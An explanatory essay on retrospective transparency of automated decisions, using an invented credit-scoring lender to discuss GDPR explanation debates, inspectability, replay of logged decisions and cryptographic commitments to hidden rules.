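# Retrospective transparency of algorithmic decisions: inspecting, decomposing and explaining a decision after it is made

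## What it means to make a decision transparent afterwards

Banks, insurers and public authorities use software to decide, wholly or in part, whom to lend to, which claims to pay and which applicants to turn away. Retrospective transparency means being able to establish, after such software has made a particular decision, how and why it did so. European writers on data protection law contrast it with prospective transparency, which means telling people how the system works in general before it makes any decision. The subject belongs partly to law, because people want grounds for contesting a refusal, and partly to computer science, because many current systems work in ways their own builders cannot easily describe.

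An invented lender will serve as the example throughout. It gives every applicant a score:

score = 500 + 20 × (years of oldest account) − 60 × (missed payments) − 15 × (recent credit enquiries)

The lender accepts anyone who scores at least 560. Ana's oldest account is 4 years old, she has missed 1 payment, and her credit record shows 2 recent enquiries (checks by lenders, usually made because someone has applied for credit). Her score is 500 + 80 − 60 − 30 = 490, so the lender refuses her.

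Ana could now ask what the lender ran, and on what data. The answer would be the formula in force that day, the threshold of 560 and the record "4, 1, 2", which would let her check whether the missed payment was really hers. She could also ask how much each factor counted. The age of her account added 80 points, the missed payment took away 60 and the enquiries took away 30. The 80 points are relative to someone whose oldest account is brand new, and a different comparison would give a different figure. Finally, she could ask why the lender refused her. "You were 70 points short" is true but not much use to her. "You missed a payment" would not fully explain the refusal either, because without the missed payment she would have scored 550 and still been refused.

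These questions follow a definition by Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2019) in *Transparency you can trust*, an article on what data protection law requires of artificial intelligence. They define retrospective transparency as revealing how and why a system reached its decision in a specific case, and describing the data processing step by step. One should be able to inspect the system's "internals", decompose a decision to see how the system is built and how it weighs things, and "ultimately" explain the decision. They add that this makes retrospective transparency important for audits. The word "ultimately" suggests that inspection and decomposition lead to explanation, but they do not spell out how the three are related.

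### Models, parameters and black boxes

The lender's formula is a model, the part of the system that computes an output, here a score, from the data of a case. The numbers 500, 20, 60 and 15 are its parameters, which technical writers often call weights. The threshold of 560 lies outside the model and turns the score into a decision. The automated decision system includes the data, the model, the threshold and any human steps, such as a clerk typing in payment histories. If that clerk entered Ana's missed payment by mistake, the error lowered her score by 60 points, and inspecting the formula would not reveal it.

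Someone at the lender may have chosen the 60 by hand. *Slave to the Algorithm?* (Edwards and Veale, 2017) describes rule-based systems of this kind as using explicitly defined logic to turn input variables into output variables. The lender may instead have used machine learning, training a model on the records of several thousand past borrowers to find the parameters that best predicted repayment. Both methods could produce the same formula, but the lender would have to explain it differently to an applicant who asked why a missed payment deducts 60 points and not 40. If someone set the number by hand, the lender could give that person's reason, good or bad, which is perhaps recorded in the minutes of a meeting. If the number came from training, the explanation is that it fitted the data on past borrowers, and nobody at the lender need have a view about whether it should be 60.

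Four parameters are easy to take in either way, but a neural network is much harder. It consists of many simple, densely connected units. Each connection has a parameter, and training adjusts these parameters to improve the network's performance on its task. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, point out that neither the developer nor the operator knows in advance what rules such a network will apply to new information. An engineer with full access can print out every parameter but will usually find none that represents anything as recognisable as "missed payments".

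People call a system a black box when they can observe its inputs and outputs but not how it turns one into the other. Either secrecy or complexity can cause this. Ana's lender is a black box to her if it keeps its formula secret, even though the formula is short. A neural network can be a black box even to the people who built it, although they can see all its parameters. Whether a model is hand-set or trained doesn't fully determine how easy it is to inspect. Zerilli and colleagues cite the observation that even fairly simple algorithms are very hard to inspect by eye once they contain hundreds of rules. Edwards and Veale call regression, a standard statistical method that produces formulas much like the lender's, "decomposable by design".

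Edwards and Veale also distinguish accounts of a whole model from accounts of one case. Computer scientists call the first kind global and the second local. A global account gives everyone the same information: the model's purpose and type, its training data, how well it predicts cases it has not seen, and roughly how it turns inputs into outputs. A local account starts from a single record. It might include what would have had to be different in that record to change the decision, which past cases resemble it most, what sort of people received similar treatment, or how often the model errs on similar people.

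For Ana's lender, the global account contains the local one, since anyone with the formula can put in 4, 1 and 2 and get 490. When a model combines hundreds of variables whose effects depend on one another, a full description becomes unwieldy, but a description of the region around one applicant may still be manageable. Edwards and Veale acknowledge that this local description is a simplification that loses unusual cases, as a trend line through a scatter of points loses the outliers. Retrospective transparency concerns one decision, so it tends to use local accounts, but it also requires some knowledge of the whole model, because nobody can tell whether 490 was the correct score for Ana without knowing what the lender computes for applicants in general.

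### Where the definition comes from

Felzmann and colleagues cite no source when they list inspecting, decomposing and explaining, so a reader has to infer the list's origins from its vocabulary and from the works they cite nearby.

The source of the inspectability requirement is fairly clear. Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues credit the concept to Zerilli and colleagues in a follow-up article, *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), and describe it as allowing a third party to examine a system and check that it meets defined standards of decision-making. Zerilli and colleagues had taken the word from professional standards and parliamentary reports, including draft recommendations by the IEEE, an engineers' association, that a system's logic and rules be open to its overseers where possible. They did not recommend inspectability as an ideal. They argue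 that nobody demands to see the inner workings of a human decision, and that explanations of automated decisions should aim at the level of ordinary human reasons. If the 2019 definition took its first requirement from their article, it turned an idea they had raised largely to question into a condition of transparency.

Edwards and Veale use "decomposition" for one of two ways of producing an explanation. A decompositional explanation uses the structures inside the model, such as weights, neurons and decision trees, to explain the patterns they encode. It needs access to most of the model. A pedagogical explanation is produced by querying the model and building a simpler model from the answers, without looking inside the original. Suppose the lender kept its formula secret but let Ana submit trial applications and see the scores. She could change the number of missed payments from 1 to 0,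 see the score rise by 60, and learn a good deal about the formula.

The distinction between looking forward and looking back is older than the debate over machine learning explanations suggests, at least in legal interpretation. Article 5(1)(a) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, requires organisations to process personal data "in a transparent manner". Felzmann and colleagues, citing Paal and Pauly's 2018 German commentary, take this to include both prospective and retrospective transparency. Thomas Helbing, a German data protection lawyer, reads the article similarly in his guide *Transparency (Article 5(1)(a) GDPR)*. He writes that its wording at first suggests that people must be able to understand the processing afterwards, and that a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) makes clear that they must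 also be able to foresee it.

On Helbing's reading, people must be able to understand the processing of their data. Felzmann and colleagues describe the retrospective element as the possibility of tracing back how and why a particular decision was reached, which is a stricter requirement. The lender could truthfully tell Ana that it had processed her account history to assess her application, and she still would not know why it had refused her.

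### Two requirements or three

Felzmann and colleagues name two notions that retrospective transparency includes, inspectability and explainability. Their next sentence lists three abilities, and the middle one, decomposing a decision, has no name of its own. It could equally be a third requirement, the last stage of inspecting or the first stage of explaining.

The sources Felzmann and colleagues cite disagree about whether decomposition is a form of inspection or of explanation. Zerilli and colleagues use "decomposition" to mean looking at an algorithm's inner workings, which makes it a form of inspection. They quote the word from Edwards and Veale, who treat it as a style of explanation. Later in the 2019 article, Felzmann and colleagues adopt a definition from Doshi-Velez and colleagues under which an explanation should let an observer determine how far a particular input influenced the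 output. Under that definition, telling Ana how much each factor counted already explains her refusal.

Some of the trouble arises because it is unclear whether "decomposition" means taking apart the model or the decision. Edwards and Veale mean a model. Felzmann and colleagues write of decomposing a decision, but they do so to understand a weighing system, which belongs to the model. In the lender's case, taking the model apart gives the weights 20, −60 and −15, which are the same for every applicant, while dividing up Ana's score gives +80, −60 and −30, which are specific to her. (−60 appears in both lists only because she missed exactly one payment.) Zerilli and colleagues come close to drawing this distinction. They class decomposition with the innards, then suggest that the most useful thing for a person to learn is how the different factors were weighed, which they count among the reasons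 a human decider could give.

The texts do not establish that inspecting, decomposing and explaining are separate requirements. That view is an interpretation of one sentence, and it would be tested by whether a system can meet one requirement while failing another. Ana's case gives it some support, because her three questions have different answers, and a lender that answered only one would leave her with a reasonable complaint about the other two.

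### Who asks, and what for

Hayes, van de Poel and Steen treat transparency as always being transparency of something, for some audience and for a particular purpose. A document that satisfies one audience can be useless to another.

Ana wants to correct a mistake, contest the refusal or do better next time. Edwards and Veale expect people in her position to ask for an explanation because the result seems anomalous to them. Some will reject the categories the system puts people into, while others only want to know whether it reached the decision soundly. Edwards and Veale also suspect that people who receive surprising results may well be statistically unusual, and that these are the cases a simplified explanation gets wrong. If they are right, explanations work badly for the people who most want them, but they say that empirical research on this was lacking.

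For an auditor, Ana is one of thousands of cases useful for checking whether the lender applied the same formula to everyone and whether the system meets a stated standard. The auditor needs version histories and parameter files that would mean nothing to Ana.

A court has to decide whether the refusal was lawful. Zerilli and colleagues observe that nobody can appeal a decision without knowing its basis, so Ana first needs some account of the refusal. But as Felzmann and colleagues put it, an explanation does not in itself justify a decision. A judge who had all of Ana's figures would still have to decide whether the lender was entitled to hold credit enquiries against her at all.

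The operator, the organisation that runs the system, also wants to know whether the model still works. Edwards and Veale note that explanations can help to show whether a model relies on correlations that are spurious, fail to generalise or have gone out of date. If frequent enquiries used to be a sign of financial trouble but now come mostly from people comparing offers, for example, the lender is taking 15 points off careful borrowers each time. However, Zerilli and colleagues point out that public bodies have often bought their systems from software firms in routine purchases. An agency that has done so may know little more about how its system works than the people it turns down.

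## How it differs from disclosure in advance

Prospective transparency, the general account people get before any decision, mostly takes the form of notices required by data protection law. According to Felzmann and colleagues, a European organisation must state in plain language who it is, what data it processes, over what period, why, and for what purpose. Ana's lender would go further than most if it published its formula and its threshold.

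Prospective and retrospective transparency differ in both timing and subject, but the timing of a disclosure does not determine whether it is general or about a particular decision. For instance, if the lender published its formula only after refusing Ana, the disclosure would be late but still general.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, classify explanations separately by subject and by timing. An explanation can concern "system functionality", meaning the general logic of a system and its expected consequences, or a specific decision, meaning the reasons and individual circumstances behind it. Either kind can come before the decision (ex ante) or after it (ex post). The four combinations are shown here for Ana.

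| | About the system in general | About Ana's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | The formula, the threshold and what the score is for | Disputed |
| After the decision | The same information, or figures on how the system has performed | Her score of 490, the data behind it and how much each factor counted |

Wachter and colleagues argue that the disputed cell is empty. Before a decision, they write, an explanation "can logically address only system functionality", because nobody can know the rationale of a decision that does not exist yet. They need this claim for a legal argument. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and the duty arises around the time they collect the data. No decision exists at that point, so Wachter and colleagues conclude that these articles cannot require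 an explanation of one. They call this the timeline problem. (Timing matters elsewhere in the law too, as in a German ruling that ties access to an adverse decision.)

They also concede that when an organisation uses a simple or linear model and discloses it fully, almost exactly as Ana's lender does, people can in principle predict the rationale of a specific decision beforehand.

### Whether a disclosed rule already settles the decision

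Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, think the concession should extend much further. Laid out as a list, their argument is roughly this:

1. The organisation has disclosed the whole rule that turns a person's data into a decision.
2. The rule will be the same when the organisation applies it.
3. The same data put through the same rule always give the same result.
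4. The person knows the data that the organisation will use.
5. Therefore the person can work out the decision, and what it rests on, before the organisation makes it.

They support premise 3 by arguing that probability enters machine learning mainly while the model is being built. A finished model is generally deterministic, so the same input produces the same output until somebody changes the model. They also reject the "case-specific decision rules" that Wachter and colleagues list among the contents of a specific explanation, because one model decides all the cases and only the data vary. For premise 4, they point out that the person asking is the person the data describe, who either has the data already or can request them under the same part of the GDPR.

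If the lender had published its formula and threshold, Ana could have worked out in advance that it would refuse her.

How much disclosing a model in advance explains about a particular decision depends on the model. If a lender disclosed a large neural network, a loan applicant could run her data through it and get a refusal without learning why. Selbst and Powles claim only that someone who can explain how a system works in general can also explain its particular decisions, and they accept that with machine learning systems, often neither is possible.

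Premise 1 is hard to satisfy, because few organisations disclose a whole rule and trade secrecy may prevent it. Selbst and Powles therefore consider how useful a partial notice would be. A list of the factors without their weights would let Ana check for errors but would explain hardly anything. A statement of how much each factor matters on average would help typical applicants but not unusual ones. Suppose the lender announced that its applicants lose the most points for missed payments. An applicant who has no missed payments but loses 135 points for nine recent enquiries would learn nothing useful from that. Selbst and Powles argue that, because the right to meaningful information belongs to each individual, a general account that does not explain her own case does not satisfy it.

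### Four ways the forecast can fail

Suppose the lender published its formula in January with a threshold of 480. Ana read the notice, calculated that her score was 490 and expected a loan. Before she applied, the lender raised the threshold to 560, so it refused her loan. The notice was true when the lender published it, and Ana had calculated her score correctly.

Selbst and Powles guard against this with the words "unless the model changes", but here the model's four parameters stayed the same and the lender changed only the threshold, which lies outside the model. Premise 2 therefore has to cover the whole automated decision system. The January notice misled only applicants scoring from 480 to 559, because anyone below 480 would have failed under either threshold and anyone at 560 or above would have passed under either. These borderline applicants have the most reason to consult a notice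 before applying.

The lender could publish every change, but some organisations have a reason to keep changing their rules. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026), an article on why organisations keep decision systems secret, cites research on Uber drivers who pooled what they knew in online communities to exploit the company's system. Uber found some of the loopholes and kept updating the system to close them.

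Errors and changes in the data can make the forecast wrong even when the rule does not change. Imagine that the threshold is still 480, but a clerk has typed 3 missed payments instead of 1. Ana expects 490 and gets 370. The decision still follows from the rule and the recorded data, but Ana reasoned from the true facts. She could ask for her record in advance, as Selbst and Powles suggest, and might catch the mistake. That would not help with data that change later. If she applied to another lender in the meantime, adding a third enquiry to her record, her score would fall to 475 and she would miss even the January threshold.

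If a loan officer can overrule the score, the formula yields only a recommendation, and nobody can deduce the decision from it. This objection has limited force against Selbst and Powles's argument, because the GDPR provisions they discuss concern decisions based solely on automated processing. They quote draft guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities under which human involvement counts only if it comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An officer who merely confirms the score does not meet that standard, and the decision can still be deduced from the formula. If the officer does meet it, the decision is not based solely on automated processing, so it falls outside their argument.

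Randomness contradicts premise 3. Selbst and Powles treat it as an oddity and say that a random draw leaves nothing to explain, because once people know that a virtual die decides, the particular roll adds no meaningful information. Some real systems use chance. New York City's school admissions process, which Cofone and Strandburg describe, combines priority rules with random lottery numbers. Language models, which they count among today's decision systems, usually choose their words by weighted random draws, so the same input can give different answers. Selbst and Powles wrote in 2017 that they knew of no machine learning models with randomised outputs, though they thought a use for them might develop.

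Even a random draw leaves something to check afterwards, so they are also too quick to say that it leaves nothing to add. Suppose the lender randomly accepted one in ten applicants scoring between 480 and 559 to find out how they repay. A notice could tell Ana in advance that her chance was 10%. Although there may be no deeper reason why her number lost, she could ask afterwards whether the lender had really entered her in the draw and whether the draw was honest.

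Wachter and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they call the limit on advance explanation a logical one. With a simple rule and full disclosure, Ana can have an explanation of her decision in advance, provided its premises hold on the day of the decision. She can only learn afterwards whether they did, including which threshold the lender used, what its record contained, whether an officer stepped in and how any draw came out. Retrospective transparency is still needed, then, even when an organisation has published everything.

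### What people can do with each

Advance notice is useful while people still have choices. Ana can withhold her data, go to a different lender, or change her circumstances before applying. If she knew the formula and the threshold of 560, she could see that waiting two years would be enough to reach it, provided she sought no other credit and missed no more payments. Her oldest account would then be 6 years old and her recent enquiries would have lapsed, so her score would be 500 + 120 − 60 = 560.

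Consent is the weakest of these uses. In practice, Felzmann and colleagues write, an organisation posts a privacy policy and the user ticks a box. Genuinely informed consent would require the organisation to adapt the information to the person, avoid subtly coercive settings and help the person think the choice through. They consider this hard to achieve even face to face with a trained professional. On voice-operated devices with no screen, the basic notice itself is difficult to deliver. And if every lender used much the same formula, Ana could refuse it only by going without a loan.

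A later account lets people find errors and contest decisions. Selbst and Powles consider information meaningful if it enables the person to do something, such as challenge the result or work out whether she has a discrimination claim. By that test, the January notice is a poor substitute for a later account because it contains neither the 560 nor the mistyped payment history.

Each kind can also serve some of the other's purposes. An accurate account of this year's refusal is advance notice for next year's application, provided the rule has not changed again. And because of the January notice, Ana can show that the lender advertised 480 and ask why it applied 560. If the lender had published nothing, she would have no reason to suspect a change.

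### The objection that disclosure invites gaming

Organisations often refuse to publish their criteria, arguing that people would game them. Cofone and Strandburg quote the standard examples, tax audits and airport security screening, where publishing the rule would help the people it is meant to catch. The worry applies to loans too. Suppose the lender counts accounts on which an applicant is only a second cardholder. If Ana knows that each year of account age earns 20 points, she can have her mother add her to a 12-year-old account. Her score becomes 500 + 240 − 60 − 30 = 650 and she passes easily, though she is no more likely to repay.

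Cofone and Strandburg accept that disclosure can let people game a system, but say that this requires four conditions together. The system must use a loose proxy for what the decision-maker cares about. The disclosure must concern a characteristic that people can change. Changing it must be easy enough to be worthwhile. And the change must improve a person's result without making them more deserving of it.

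The borrowed account meets all four conditions, but most other things Ana might do with the formula do not. She cannot undo a missed payment. Paying on time from now on makes her a better risk, and getting a mistyped payment removed makes the score more accurate. Cofone and Strandburg count neither as gaming, since society should want both outcomes. Avoiding new enquiries is harder to classify, because it might reflect more careful borrowing or hide financial trouble that a lender would be right to worry about.

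So the objection justifies withholding some details, perhaps how the lender treats shared accounts, though it would be better to fix the rule so that those accounts stop counting. It does not justify withholding the whole formula from everyone, since an auditor can see the sensitive part without any applicant seeing it. Applicants also cannot game the lender's choice of training data or of what to predict, because the designer alone makes those choices. With complex models, it is often unclear which combination of changes would help an applicant. Cofone and Strandburg also cite modelling work by Wang and colleagues, who found that making an algorithm transparent may increase its predictive power despite gaming.

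Explaining decisions after they are made can also reveal the rule, so the gaming objection usually raised against advance disclosure applies here too. The lender's formula has four unknown numbers, so four applicants with suitably different records could compare their scores and solve for all four numbers. The Uber drivers pooled their knowledge in a similar way. A lender with a serious gaming problem has to consider what it reveals both before and after a decision.

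Cofone and Strandburg's larger contribution is to ask whether the organisation raising the objection can be trusted to weigh it. They borrow the principal-agent problem from economics, in which someone (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) but has interests of their own and knows things the principal does not. They treat the public as the principal and decision-makers as its agents. This is a familiar way to view public agencies, and they extend it to private lenders and employers because discrimination and consumer law gives such firms duties to the public. A lender saves money by using a crude formula, while much of the harm falls on the people it wrongly refuses. Because secrecy keeps the public from seeing how crude the formula is, the lender has a motive to exaggerate the danger of gaming, and more generally to resist disclosure that would benefit the public.

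A lender with a motive to exaggerate may still be right about shared accounts, and Cofone and Strandburg do not say that regulators should ignore such warnings. They propose starting with information that nobody can game, such as how often the system errs, in which direction and for which groups. Strong disparities between groups, or lopsided errors, would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the organisation could try to rebut.

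Error figures of this kind are general information given after decisions, which is the cell of the table that the legal dispute mostly ignores. A notice published before launch could not contain them for the system in real use, and an explanation of Ana's refusal would not reveal them. In lending, a lender sees which accepted borrowers default but never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can directly measure only one of its two kinds of error. One way to estimate the other is to accept borderline applicants at random, as described above.

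### The objection that a later account comes too late

By the time Ana learns why the lender refused her, she may have lost the flat she wanted to buy. Felzmann and colleagues point out that, in general, an explanation given after a decision does not protect a person from its consequences. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, add that individual rights in privacy law have tended to place an unreasonable burden on the average person. They warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which information creates an illusion of remedy.

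The objection is strongest where a decision cannot be reversed. The lender can reconsider a loan next week, but it cannot bring back a flat that has gone to someone else. Still, lateness alone does not make advance notice the better remedy. No notice about the formula would have told Ana that a clerk would mistype her record. The objection does show that some faults are worth finding before they harm anyone. If credit enquiries are a bad basis for refusing loans, explaining thousands of refusals one at a time is a slow way to discover it.

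Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, propose that organisations should have to justify in advance the inferences they draw about people. They argue that European data protection law gives people some control over the data collected about them but very little over what organisations conclude from it. For example, someone can have a wrong address corrected much more easily than a wrong opinion of her reliability. On their reading, the European Court of Justice has limited the law mainly to checking the inputs, leaving people to challenge the evaluation under whatever other laws cover the case.

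Under the proposed right, an organisation planning to draw a "high-risk inference" would first have to show that the inference was reasonable. It would have to say why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could also challenge unreasonable inferences afterwards. In a blog post with the same title, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018) mention third parties that have used Facebook data to decide who is eligible for loans. A lender doing this would have to justify using social media activity to judge creditworthiness, not just disclose that it does so.

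It is not entirely clear which inferences count as high-risk. The 2019 article includes inferences that invade privacy or damage reputation, and also those that are hard to verify because they are predictions or opinions but are still used in important decisions. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the proposal, as worded, requires an inference to meet both conditions. Ana's score is a prediction about repayment that decides whether she gets a loan, so the article's definition covers it. The summary's definition covers it only if the score also invades her privacy or damages her reputation, which is debatable. The summary adds that there should be minimum thresholds for testing the methods before and after deployment.

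Felzmann and colleagues class this right as prospective transparency and suggest that, together with a right to explanation, it would provide transparency before and after the decision. It would require the organisation to defend the rule, not just describe it as an ordinary notice does. Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge that the right would have to be balanced against interests such as trade secrets and the freedom to conduct a business.

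Even a lender that met the requirement in full could have treated Ana as it did. It might show convincingly that account age, missed payments and enquiries predict repayment, and then raise its threshold from 480 to 560 to take fewer risks. The lender's inference about Ana, a score of 490, would be the same before and after the change. She would need a record of what the lender ran on the day it made the decision to find out which threshold it applied to her.

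## Inspectability: access to the system and to the record of the decision

Inspectability is enough access to a system, and to the records of a decision, for someone to check what the organisation ran and on what data. In Ana's case, this covers seven things her lender would need to have kept, including the threshold. An inspector who lacked any one of them could miss a fault.

| What the inspector needs | For Ana's refusal | A fault that could go unnoticed without it |
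|---|---|---|
| Code | The instructions that read her record, apply the formula and compare the score with the threshold | A bug that miscounts years |
| Parameters | 500, 20, 60 and 15 | A weight that someone entered wrongly |
| Version in force | The release running on the day of the decision | An old formula that the lender had meant to replace |
| Input as the system read it | 4, 1, 2 | A mistyped payment history |
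| Output | 490 | A score that someone altered after the calculation |
| Threshold | 560 | A change from the advertised 480 |
| Human steps | Who entered the data, and whether an officer confirmed or overruled the result | An override that nobody mentioned |

The words "as the system read it" matter because the file in the lender's archive can differ from the numbers that reached the formula.

### What each kind of access can establish

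An inspector can query the system, examine its internals or consult its records. Querying means submitting cases and observing the results, as Ana could do with trial applications if the lender kept its formula secret. It shows how the system currently behaves on the cases tried. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, warn that such tests reveal little about untried inputs, even very similar ones, or about why two inputs got different results. Suppose the lender's code has an extra line that deducts 100 points from anyone with more than five recent enquiries. An inspector who tries only applications with five or fewer will recover all four parameters correctly but miss the deduction.

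Someone with access to the internals could read the line. They could also run every test an outsider can, and choose the tests better. If the code treats a whole class of inputs identically, for example, testing one of them is enough. Kroll and colleagues cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given property. But a lender only needs to check its own program, and Kroll and colleagues add that testing works much better on programs designed to be tested.

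The lender may have changed the system since Ana's decision, so neither querying it nor examining its internals shows what happened to her. An inspector needs records, such as a log of inputs and outputs. If the log shows inputs of "4, 1, 2" and an output of 490, the inspector still needs the formula or a working copy of the system to check that 490 was the correct result.

Hauer, Krafft and Zweig (2023), in *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability of artificial intelligence*, list 18 measures that cover a system's life from its first requirements to its evaluation in use. Fifteen are disclosures, such as how the developers collected their data, why they chose each variable and how well the system performed in tests. Hauer and colleagues reserve the word "inspectability" for the other three, which let outsiders put questions of their own:

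- access to the data used to build the system
- access to the system's output for any input the inspector chooses
- access to its output in real operation

They estimate that the cost would be mostly low for publishing the disclosures, moderate for opening the data, and high for giving access to outputs, partly because the operator has to protect personal data and may expose trade secrets. These rough estimates leave out the cost of the testing and auditing that produces some of the information.

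Hauer and colleagues consider access to outputs the most valuable kind for deciding whether a system is suitable. That makes sense for an auditor deciding whether the lender should use its formula at all. It would help Ana less, because a system can pass every suitability test and still have misread her file. Access to real operation is closer to what she needs, because it can include the inputs and outputs of people the system has already assessed. But the list doesn't include keeping a complete record of one decision.

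### The rule, the code and the run

*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency in a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data. For Ana's lender, these would be knowledge of the formula, of how the code applies it (for example, whether it counts a 47-month-old account as 3 years or 4), and of what the computer did with her record on the day of the decision.

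Creel, a philosopher of science, takes many of her examples from research. When cosmologists ran the same model through two standard software packages and compared the results, they found coding errors unknown to their field. They had understood the algorithm but not everything the code was doing. Cosmic rays can also flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the data, which nobody could discover by studying the algorithm or the code. Creel argues that people can have any of the three kinds of knowledge without the others.

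Run transparency is the retrospective kind, because a run takes place on a particular date and concerns one applicant. The lender could disclose the formula and the code before anyone applied, since they are the same for all applicants. None of the changes and errors that could have spoiled Ana's forecast would have changed the formula, so an inspector would find them only by looking at what the system did on the day it made her forecast.

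Creel's concept is not a perfect match, because it covers more than the record of one decision. It also includes knowledge of how people collected the data. Her example is risk scores for criminal defendants that rely on racially skewed arrest figures. That flaw affects many runs, and a general notice could disclose it in advance.

Creel also addresses the worry that computers work too fast for anyone to follow. She points out that nobody needs to follow a calculation as it happens, since the code and the log make a simple one understandable immediately afterwards. But people may have full access to a very large program and still be unable to follow it.

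### A replay, step by step

A replay runs the recorded version of the system again on the recorded data to see whether the same decision results. For Ana, it would go like this:

1. Find her decision in the log and note the date, the version number, the score and the outcome.
2. Load that version, with its parameters and threshold, even if the lender has since replaced it.
3. Take her data from her file: 4, 1, 2.
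4. Set the system's clock, and anything else it consults, to the day of the decision.
5. Run the system and compare the new score and outcome with the stored ones.

Suppose the stored score is 470, but the replay gives 490. One year of account age is worth 20 points, so the system may have read 3 years instead of 4, which would give 500 + 60 − 60 − 30 = 470. The inspector must then determine whether the system misread the file or the file changed after the decision.

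If the system took a 3 from a file that contained a 4, it has a fault that may affect other applicants. If someone corrected the opening date of Ana's account a week after the refusal, the system worked properly on data that were wrong at the time. It is also possible that the file holds only the opening date and the system calculates the account's age from it. In that case, if the account was 47 months old when Ana applied, and the inspector forgot step 4 and replayed the decision two months later, the system's figure of 3 years would be right and the replay would be wrong. The inspector can tell these cases apart only if the lender stored the input as the system read it, with the time, and kept a history of changes to the file.

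Faults other than a misread year would also produce a gap of 20. An older version of the formula that gave 15 points per year would have scored Ana at 500 + 60 − 60 − 30 = 470. The current version would have given the same score if her enquiries had loaded but her account history had not, because 0 years, 0 missed payments and 2 enquiries give 500 − 30 = 470. In that case, the lender refused her without counting the missed payment. Replaying other applicants' decisions would help to narrow down the cause. If the lender had used the older version by mistake, the gap would grow with the age of the account and reach 50 points at 10 years.

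The lender would have refused Ana at either 470 or 490 with a threshold of 560, but with a threshold of 480, the higher score would have got her the loan. Even at 560, the mismatch is worth investigating because the same fault could change the outcome for an applicant whose score is closer to the threshold.

A replay that matches the original score shows that the lender applied its formula to the data it had recorded, but not that those data were correct. If the clerk mistyped Ana's payment history, the replay repeats the mistake and gives the same wrong score. To find such an error, Ana has to compare the recorded data with her own bank statements.

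A system that uses chance is harder to replay because the inspector also needs the random numbers it used. Kroll and colleagues add that a program's behaviour can depend on its surroundings, such as a database that changes quickly or other programs on the same machine. One solution is to capture the whole environment so that an analyst can replay it, but they call this unwieldy.

Language models have both problems. To replay an answer, an inspector needs the exact version of the model, all the text it received, the settings and the random numbers used to pick its words. Even with random choice switched off, the same request can produce different answers, because the way the operator's computers group requests can slightly change how they round numbers. That can change one word, and with it all the text that follows. If the lender rented the model from another company, that company may also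 have withdrawn the version used. A lender using a language model should therefore store the answer it acted on, since it may never be able to reproduce it.

### Why source code is neither necessary nor sufficient

People who demand to inspect a system often ask for its source code, the instructions its programmers wrote. Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair.

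Access to source code is not sufficient because most people cannot read code, and even experts often struggle to predict from it what a program will do. With machine learning, the code may reveal only the method of training and not the rule that resulted. Hauer and colleagues distinguish the code that trains the model from the code that contains the trained model and applies it to new cases. The settings used in training usually lie outside the code, and with some methods even the order of the training data changes the result. A lender could publish all its training code and Ana would still not know that a missed payment deducts 60 points.

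Disclosing the code is not enough to check a past decision, mainly because people can still wonder whether the organisation used the disclosed rule in their own case. The lender's code would be the same whether its computer read Ana's account age as 3 or 4.

Inspectors often do not need source code because they can check a system in other ways. Hauer and colleagues point to querying the system. Kroll and colleagues prefer to have it produce evidence, as it makes each decision, that it followed a fixed rule. But whether an inspector needs the code depends on what they are looking for. To find or rule out the hidden line about more than five enquiries, they would have to read the code, happen to test the right case, or obtain a proof that no such line exists. The existence of other checks is therefore a better argument against publishing code to everyone than against letting an auditor read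 it.

Kroll and colleagues also argue that organisations should design systems for oversight from the beginning, because the tools available then are far more powerful than any they can add later. For example, if the lender did not store Ana's input in March, an inspector who arrives in June may be unable to reconstruct it, however much access the lender offers.

Storing it may not be enough either. Kroll and colleagues note that logs are ordinary files, which people can rewrite to show events that never happened. The lender could change the stored 470 to 490 before the inspector came. It could make this harder by sending its logs to a restricted system elsewhere, but Ana would then have to trust whoever runs it.

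### Checking a rule without seeing it

Kroll and colleagues want organisations to be able to demonstrate "procedural regularity", meaning that they fixed the rule before they knew whom it would affect, did not design it to disadvantage a particular person, and applied the same rule to everyone. Edward Felten, a co-author of the article, calls a public algorithm accountable if a sceptical member of the public can verify afterwards that a particular output was correct (quoted in P2P Foundation's *Accountable Algorithms*). Two cryptographic tools can make this verification possible even when the rule is secret.

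A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. In January, the lender publishes a value computed from its formula. The value reveals nothing about the formula, but the lender cannot later produce a different formula that fits it. If a court orders the lender to disclose the formula in June, everyone can see whether it is the one the lender used for Ana.

One common scheme hides a number m by combining it with a random number r:

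commitment = gᵐ × hʳ

Here g and h are public numbers, and the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a very large prime. The random number r hides m. If nobody knows how g and h are related, it is infeasible in practice to find another pair of values for m and r that gives the same commitment.

Commitments of this kind allow some arithmetic on the hidden numbers. Say the lender publishes commitments A, B, C and D to its parameters 500, 20, 60 and 15. Ana can then compute A × B⁴ ÷ C ÷ D², using her own record of 4, 1 and 2. Multiplying powers adds their exponents and dividing subtracts them, so the result is a commitment to 500 + 80 − 60 − 30 = 490. The lender reveals the score of 490 and the corresponding combination of its random numbers, and Ana checks that they match the commitment she computed. If they do, she knows her score came from the parameters the lender fixed in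 January, without having seen any of them.

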